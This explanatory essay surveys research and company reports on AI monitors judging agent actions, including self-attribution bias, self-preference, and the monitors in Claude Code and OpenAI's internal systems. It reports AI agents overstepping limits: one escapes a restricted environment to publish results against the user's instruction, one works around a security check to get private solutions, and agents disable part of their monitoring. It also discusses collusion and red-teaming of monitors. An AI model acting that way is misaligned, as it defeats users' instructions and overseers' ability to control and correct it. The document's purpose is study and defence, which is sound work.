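Developers often let an agent check its own work because this takes no second model. A coding agent may review a change before submitting it, or an assistant may rate the risk of an action it is about to take. The monitor then has the same training as the agent and can share all of its errors. It may also judge an action more leniently because the action is its own. Comparisons between different models cannot reveal this bias.

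A model can approve its own mistake for at least three reasons, which researchers have often failed to distinguish. Self-preference is the tendency to favour its own output when choosing among alternatives, such as ranking its own refund plan above a better one from another model. A knowledge gap can make a model misjudge an action no matter who took it. For example, a model that assumes the first search result is the right customer will accept account 4417 even if another model chose it. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A model with this bias might notice a second customer named Anna Berg when reviewing another agent's run but miss her when reviewing its own.

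Checking an action in a new conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but a model that lacks the knowledge to recognize an error will still miss it.

### One action, three places in the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate actions under three conditions. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote an action and rated it in one response. In the later-turn condition, the action appeared in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating. In the fresh-context condition, the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. The researchers also varied whether the model rating the action had actually produced it.

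The researchers tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. In one coding task, models repaired bugs from SWE-bench and rated each patch for correctness. The researchers used the projects' own tests to check which patches worked. In another task, they planted instructions in code comments to use unsafe programming practices, such as insecure system commands. They kept only the patches that followed those instructions, then asked the models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks involved phishing emails, fake virus warnings and an office assistant that could leak confidential documents.

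The table gives the AUROC for telling working patches from failing ones. All the patches came from GPT-5.

| Where the rating takes place | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of patches wrongly when it rated them in a fresh context. It ranked 11 in 100 wrongly when it gave the rating in the same turn as the patch, and 8 in 100 when it gave the rating in a later turn. Its ratings rose mostly for the patches that failed, which are the ones a monitor has to catch.

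In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. Claude Opus 4 rated some real leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Changes this extreme were five to ten times as common toward lower risk ratings as toward higher ones.

GPT-5 identified its failing patches when shown them in a fresh context, so a knowledge gap can't explain the drop in AUROC. The planted comments may explain part of the result for unsafe patches, since a model that rates its patch in the same turn has just read the comment that misled it. But the bias also appeared in the ordinary bug repairs, which contained no such comments.

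The fresh-context figure of 0.99 is surprisingly high. The code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* could barely tell wrong code from correct code. A commenter discussing *Self-Attribution Bias* on the forum LessWrong noted that most models rated GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The accuracy may therefore depend heavily on which patches the researchers used. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is better evidence than the 0.99 alone, since the model and the task stayed the same.

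### A label has less effect than a place in the conversation

To test for this bias, Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in fresh contexts, labeled as the model's own work, as another model's, or with no author. Each model's average risk ratings under these three conditions usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings fell well below that range when the patch appeared in the model's own turn. A developer who tested only the labels would therefore miss the bias.

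In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did find that labels affected models' ratings. They asked ten models to choose 20 of 200 ready-made ingredients for a story, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then rated sets of ingredients for qualities such as originality and coherence. On a seven-point scale, the same set scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model", regardless of which model had chosen it. When the models rated research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

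The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Labels probably have a small effect that shows up clearly over thousands of ratings, at least where there is no right answer. Leaving the label out does no harm, but it won't help much if the action still appears in the model's own turn.

### Testing a monitor on the agent's own actions

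Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches, even in the formats that lowered GPT-5's own score. Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be a better judge, so to rule this out, Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches by each of the others. The shift between a fresh context and a later turn was largest when a model rated its own patch and often disappeared when it rated another model's. So something in the model's own output seems to matter, as well as the format.

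A model's bias toward its own actions is easy to miss because developers usually test a monitor on a fixed collection of recorded actions, most of them by other models. Suppose failing patches in the collection score about 4, so the developer blocks every patch rated below 6. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent and rates that agent's failing patches at 7, it will approve them. The developer needs test cases that the agent produced, judged in the format that the live monitor will use.

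The pattern has exceptions. In the phishing and virus-warning scenarios, models rated risks lower when the conversation attributed an action to them, even though the researchers had written the actions in advance. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The bias was weaker on essays and multiple-choice questions and varied between models.

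All these tasks were short. The experiments did not cover runs with many turns, or agents that replace old parts of the conversation with summaries, so the size of the bias in long workflows is unknown.

### Two places to check the refund

Suppose the shop wants its agent's model to answer one question before step 7: does this payment go to the right customer?

The easy way to have a model judge its own action is to ask in the conversation where it has been working, which is the later-turn condition. The model then reads the question after six steps of its own, four of which treat account 4417 as the customer's. Much of this method's appeal is that it saves computation, because the provider can reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation.

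It is better to open a new conversation and put the evidence in the user's message: Anna Berg's request, the address that received the code, the full search result with both accounts, and the proposed payment. The message should leave out the agent's remark that it has found the customer's account. The model has to process this material from the start, but a few records are much shorter than the whole run. The shop should test the check on wrong refunds that this agent has made, since it may flag another model's wrong refunds more easily than its own.

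### Self-preference after controlling for quality

A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and code, where correctness can be checked. On the mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B's answer was seldom the wrong one, so it was right in about 97% of the cases in which it preferred its own. But when its answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. The 86% matters more for a monitor, which is meant to catch errors.

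Even that figure doesn't establish a bias towards the model's own work, because a question the model got wrong is probably hard for it, and it may be unable to recognise the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare again.

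| Judge, on factual questions | Preference for its own wrong answer | Preference for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |

Only the difference counts as self-preference. In reproductions of four earlier studies, the control explained about 90% of the effect those studies would have reported. About half of the individual tests still showed a significant preference, which was often largest in the bigger models. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries less support than it gave inferior summaries from other models.

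The newest replication, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found self-preference in all eight models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for its quality, but it can't show which judge was right, and the physicians' own review of the answers was incomplete.

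Revealing the names reduced the gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions, so hiding authorship is a poor defence against self-preference.

A sibling model from the same developer is not much better as a judge. Each developer in the study had two models, and judges from the same developer placed the pair's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, including each model's judgement of its own answer. Together with the figure of 1.22, this implies that a model ranked its own answer about 1.4 places higher, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher, than judges from other developers did.

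By contrast, Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference when their models rated unlabelled sets of story ingredients, after controlling for the quality of the sets and excluding two judges that gave most sets one of two adjacent scores. The sets contained no prose by the models, so self-preference may depend on familiar wording or reasoning. A bare tool call has little of either, so self-preference probably matters more when a monitor compares written plans or finished answers than when it judges one payment.

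### Errors that a model corrects only for others

Models can also fail to start checking their own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is

1 − (success with the error in the model's response) / (success with the error in the user's message).

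If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors when they appear in the user's message, but only 28 when the same errors appear in its own response, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors included some that any of the models could recognise, such as a wrong answer to 1 + 1.

The models were often able to correct the error but did not start doing so on their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the failure to training data. Most example answers in the usual training collections contain no word that marks a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while those written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%.

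Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, so this failure should be less common in agents built on them. It also differs from self-attribution bias in that Tsui's models had to notice the error unprompted, whereas a monitor is explicitly asked to judge. Being asked can prompt a model to check, but in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues it did not make the check impartial.

### What the proposed remedies achieve

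GPT-5's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10 higher in a fresh context than in the agent's conversation, which is the direct evidence for using a fresh context. According to the researchers' summary of *Self-Attribution Bias*, models showed very little leniency towards their own patches when rating them in a fresh context.

A smaller experiment found less benefit. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review the material.

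| Review | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| A second time, in the same session | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Once, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The fresh review did clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its advantage over a single same-session review could be due to chance. The languages also differed, with fresh reviews in English and the others in Korean. Because the errors were planted, self-attribution bias had less opportunity to affect the results than it would with the model's own mistakes. In every setting, the reviewer missed more than 70% of the errors.

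Hiding the agent's explanation addresses a different problem, which is that a persuasive explanation can mislead any monitor. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges approved more failed runs when the agent's reasoning was rewritten and its actions were left unchanged, and that warning the judges helped only partly. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors that saw less of the record often did better than those that saw all of it. But Xu and Gao's tests showed that an agent's reasoning can also reveal a mistake, so a developer should measure the effect of hiding the reasoning before doing so.

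Studies conflict on whether longer reasoning makes judges less biased towards their own work. Chen and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before their verdict preferred their own wrong answers less often. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen models even showed more self-preference. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned and found no consistent change in self-attribution bias. Reasoning may help a judge work out the right answer without making it stricter towards its own work.

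Using a different model as the monitor avoids self-attribution bias almost entirely, and self-preference too if the two models are not closely related. They can still make the same errors, as described in the previous section. The monitor also has to be good at the task. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how well models solved a type of problem and how well they judged answers to it, so an unrelated but weaker monitor could easily miss more errors than the agent's own model would.

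A fresh context does not remove self-preference, since the medical judges favored their own answers without seeing who had written them. It also adds no facts, so it cannot help if the search tool returned only the wrong Anna Berg's account. Even if the new conversation includes both accounts, the same model may still take the first match.

Knowledge gaps may account for the largest share of the remaining failures. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. With the apparent author changed, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. An explicit request to check might have raised that share, and GPT-5 did far better on its own patches.

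## Monitors in deployed systems: what developers have reported

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitors that they run on real agent work. Anthropic's monitor is part of its product Claude Code and decides whether individual actions may go ahead. OpenAI's reviews the work of agents that its own staff use. Each monitor is a model from the same developer as the agent it watches, so the two could share errors. Both accounts include figures from real use, which benchmarks cannot supply, but each company chose what to measure and publish about its own system.

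### Which actions reach the monitor

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described auto mode, which hands most of the decisions to a second model. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans on August 14. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

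Fixed rules settle most cases before the second model is involved.

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading files, searching text, or anything the user has narrowly pre-approved | Runs at once |
| Writing or editing files inside the project folder | Runs at once |
| Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools | The second model decides first |

Edits inside the project skip the check because the user can review them later through version control. This saves time but leaves the edits unchecked when they are made. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, cite an earlier stress test in which many actions that changed something never reached the second model.

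Users can also create gaps. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Anthropic considers many of those rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything, because permission to run any Python program covers almost any action. Auto mode suspends these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

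### What counts as permission

The second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a language model with a long prompt. The prompt lists more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or weakening security settings. It also lists exceptions, and customers can change both lists. The classifier then decides whether the user authorised the action. By default, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised.

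In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent searches the company's computers, picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block the deletion because the user never named that job and it may belong to someone else. The refund agent made the same kind of choice when it opened the first of two matching accounts. A monitor with this rule could stop the payment to account 4417, even with no information about the second Anna Berg, because the customer never mentioned that account. But the same rule could also stop a payment to the right account, since the agent would have found that one by searching too.

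The classifier can't resolve this by reading the search results, because Anthropic withholds them to protect it from planted instructions. A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain an attack. An attacker's text therefore has to get past that detector and then steer the agent into an action that the classifier accepts. Withholding the results removes one source of shared failure, because the text that misled the agent never reaches the classifier.

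By August, Anthropic had begun to give the classifier a few facts. The classifier now receives the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's status, public or private, before an upload. These facts cover only particular types of action, but separate evidence of this kind would have exposed the wrong account in the refund run.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the refusal. If the agent reaches the limit on refusals and no user is present to ask, the software ends the run.

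When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the task as if from a user, so a classifier watching only that agent would treat even an unauthorised task as authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, and again on the second agent's actions before the results are returned, though this second check can only attach a warning.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

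The published rates suggest that these mistakes enter mostly at the classifier's second stage, which reviews the fast filter's alarms. It cleared about 95% of the false alarms on harmless actions, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on the 52 real overeager actions. Those wrongly cleared actions, five or six of the 52, make up roughly 60% of all the misses. The counts are small, but they fit Anthropic's explanation, because the second stage weighs the evidence for consent.

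These misses look like shared failures. The agent and the classifier both read the same vague request as permission for a drastic step. Anthropic's figures can't show whether this happened because the two models are related or because the request was vague.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Auto mode replaces a person, so its miss rate matters mainly in comparison with a person's. For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. None of these commands ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. The classifier judged the same commands.

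Anthropic reports that the testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). These counts include 800 commands that only the classifier blocked and 6 that only the testers blocked. The other entries in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
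| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught (137 of 937), but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). At their average rate, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. If the trials were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier's misses may all come from one or two of them.

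Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have helped very little. The classifier alone let through 11.0% of the dangerous commands, and the two together would have let through 10.4%. The correlation between their errors is only 0.09, but the maximum possible at these error rates is 0.14. A person shares no training data or ancestry with a language model, so the most likely explanation for the overlap is that some commands didn't look dangerous to either.

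The study is weaker evidence about people who review only a few important decisions. The testers had to approve a long series of harmless requests, and their attention faded. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. They also had no code of their own at stake. Real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they seem to look more closely at some decisions. A clerk who saw one refund a day, with both email addresses side by side, might do much better than these testers.

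Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier on the harmless requests in those sessions. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the classifier's 89% is meaningful only if its false-alarm rate was also low in this test, as it was on employees' tool calls in March.

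### When the user never stated the limit

Later tests of the same classifier produced very different miss rates, because they used different kinds of bad action.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Published | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Real overeager actions by employees' agents | March 2026 | 17% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | August 2026 | 11% |
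| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after changes | August 2026 | 12%, then 7% |
| Unauthorised actions after vague requests | November 2026 | 54% |

The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted its attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

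The 54% comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested the monitors in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents did 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches of code. The benchmark deliberately leaves some limits out of its requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets when it should delete only the user's own. Each monitor judged the actions of its own product's agent.

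Claude Code's classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 5, approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. It was inconsistent, approving 10 and 16 of the same actions in two repeats. Codex's monitor approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones.

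A more capable monitor would not have solved this problem, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. The agent and its monitor both lacked this information, and a different model could not have supplied it. When nine models judged the same actions, the miss rate ranged from 29% to 87%, but the setting that best separated out-of-scope from authorised actions still blocked 30% of the authorised ones. As in the code reviews in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, changing the model mostly changed how readily the monitor gave approval.

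Yang and colleagues then gave each request an extra sentence stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete. The monitors judged the same recorded actions again.

| Monitor | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
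| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The researchers derived the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key. Real instructions are often incomplete or partly wrong, so these results are about the best a user could hope for.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the monitors. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Without those sentences, 13 tasks had ended with unauthorised changes under Claude Code, 54 under Codex and 24 under Qwen Code. For failures of this kind, a developer may gain more from having the agent ask about unclear limits than from improving the monitor, though nobody has measured how often the agent would have to ask.

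The experiment also measured how much more a monitor misses when it can't read tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier search result. When the limits were stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations with tool results hidden and 4% with them included. The records that the monitors read contained no planted instructions, so the experiment measured the drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool results but not the protection it provides.

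Codex's monitor still approved some actions that it had identified as unauthorised. It rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. Almost all of its explanations for those 16 mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A fixed rule to block every unauthorised action would have stopped them.

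### Figures from ordinary use

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to the use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode.

The comparison is suggestive, but users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode produced 24 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000. If the systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto-mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Meta's trial of Wink avoided both problems by turning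 the monitor on for half of the traffic and comparing all sessions.

The productivity figures have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users in companies produce about 25% more code changes, but teams that adopt auto mode early may have been more productive already. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions, which would be expected after removing most approval requests.

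Vorwerck's interviews are more informative about where users don't trust the monitor. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each code review himself before Claude sends it to another team. A cloud engineer at Gusto goes back to checking every action by hand when he works on live systems. Garner Health's platform manager configured auto mode to never approve messages to other people. All three want a person to approve actions that affect others or are hard to reverse, and Anthropic recommends the same for important changes to live systems.

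One of Anthropic's tests did compare agents with and without a monitor. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, which includes a monitor, but only 0.09% (about 2 in 2,160 attempts) succeeded without one, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a monitor. With the monitor in Codex, the rate fell to 5.83%, a reduction of about two thirds. However, Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its monitor.

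### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the coding work that agents did inside the company. The rest came mainly from unusual or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent had read, written and done, including the private reasoning that Anthropic hides from its classifier. Serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

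Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this system reviews work after the agent has acted. In the refund example, a clerk might hear about the wrong payment within half an hour but could not stop it. However, the monitor has time to read the whole record, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting the agent.

OpenAI found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no real cases of sabotage or of an agent pursuing a hidden goal. The absence of such cases is only as convincing as the monitor's ability to detect them. A reader raised this point with one of the researchers, asking why a copy of the newest model would report scheming if that model began to scheme.

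The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern OpenAI should measure, but thought relying mainly on the most powerful models made sense for now. The misbehaviour seen so far came from agents that were too intent on completing their tasks, and a strong model was well suited to detecting it. OpenAI also had several monitors check each run, some built on older models.

Adding older models is a reasonable precaution. If any one monitor can send a run to a reviewer, an extra monitor can only reduce the number of missed cases, though it also adds false alarms. An older model also protects against a fault that first appeared in the newest one. But models from one developer often share training data and methods, and in the experiments on shared errors, they gave the same wrong answers more often than unrelated models did. Another reader pointed out that small, cheap versions of a new model may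 have the same faults, because developers train them on its output. The researcher's reply did not include the most useful figure, which is the number of confirmed cases that an older monitor flagged and the newest one passed.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable outcomes

The failures that OpenAI described in July 2026 came from a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

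In one case, the user told the agent to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The agent instead followed the instructions for the benchmark it was working on, which asked participants to submit results publicly, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Submitting results is a normal last step in such a task, so a monitor could recognize that it was wrong here only by keeping track of the user's initial instruction.

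In another case, the agent was assigned a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted private solutions. It tried to obtain them, and when a security check blocked an attempt, it looked for a way around the check. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. The agent stated in its reasoning that it meant to get around the check, which would have been clear evidence for a monitor that read the reasoning. Anthropic's classifier would have had to infer that intent from the agent's actions.

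After pausing access to the model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added the whole-trajectory monitor described earlier. When that monitor pauses a session, the user can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

To test the changes, OpenAI recreated a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat the original behaviour. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems to reflect the lack of damage more than the agent's decision to issue the command.

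OpenAI had seen no serious violation in the several weeks after it restored access. Nobody can tell how much of this is due to the monitor, because OpenAI had also retrained the model and given users more control, and there was no comparison group. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it does not report how many there were.

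OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers that the company's internal system had by October. Probes read the agent's activations, a model reviews the record, and an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow before people respond. This design could reduce shared failures if the probes catch errors that the reviewing model misses, as an activation detector caught errors that a text detector missed in the tests by Naagarajan and Streif. But the later layers can't correct the earlier layers' misses if they only examine what those layers have flagged.

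Two outside researchers, one from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found several previously unknown weaknesses in its agent monitoring as it stood in July (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). A similar review in March of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring also found new weaknesses, though METR (2026) judged that none seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report.

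A monitor can catch bad actions only in the traffic it reviews. The two evaluators estimated that OpenAI's system could review nearly all the work of the company's internal coding agents, in line with OpenAI's own figure, but only between 75% and 94% of all agent traffic from its strongest models. If a monitor covers 75% of the traffic and catches 83% of the bad actions in it, it catches about 62% of all bad actions.

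The monitor also has to stay on. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported in October that agents had turned off part of this monitoring. Schneider's theorem about what a monitor can enforce assumes that the watched program cannot turn the monitor off.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Developers can count only the failures that were detected. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed. The classifier may well be worse at catching those.

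OpenAI's March report had a similar limitation. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees report only the problems they notice. Even for those problems, a monitor with a perfect record on a small number of cases could still miss many others. If employees had reported 30 cases and the monitor had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

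Anthropic's study with testers shows how large this bias can be, because the dangerous commands were known in advance. The classifier's true miss rate was 11%. If Anthropic had known only about the 143 commands that people blocked, the miss rate would have appeared to be 4%, because the classifier caught 137 of them.

At both companies, failures that a monitor shares with its agent may go unnoticed for the same reason. When the agent and monitor both accept a wrong account number, there is no alarm or refusal, and the log looks like that of a successful run. A low number of recorded incidents could therefore mean that the agent rarely errs or that the monitor makes the same mistakes.

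The direct remedy is to thoroughly examine a random sample of runs that the monitor passed. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods. Audits work well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 passed runs contains a serious missed failure, an audit of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 runs. The auditor must also recognise the failure, which is doubtful if it is another model from the same family.

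monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test separately whether its monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent that had escaped control, and can be trusted. Evaluators can plant failures and count how many the monitor catches, so they know what it missed. The tests on recorded runs showed the drawback of this approach, which is that planted faults can be much easier to detect than the ones agents make on their own.
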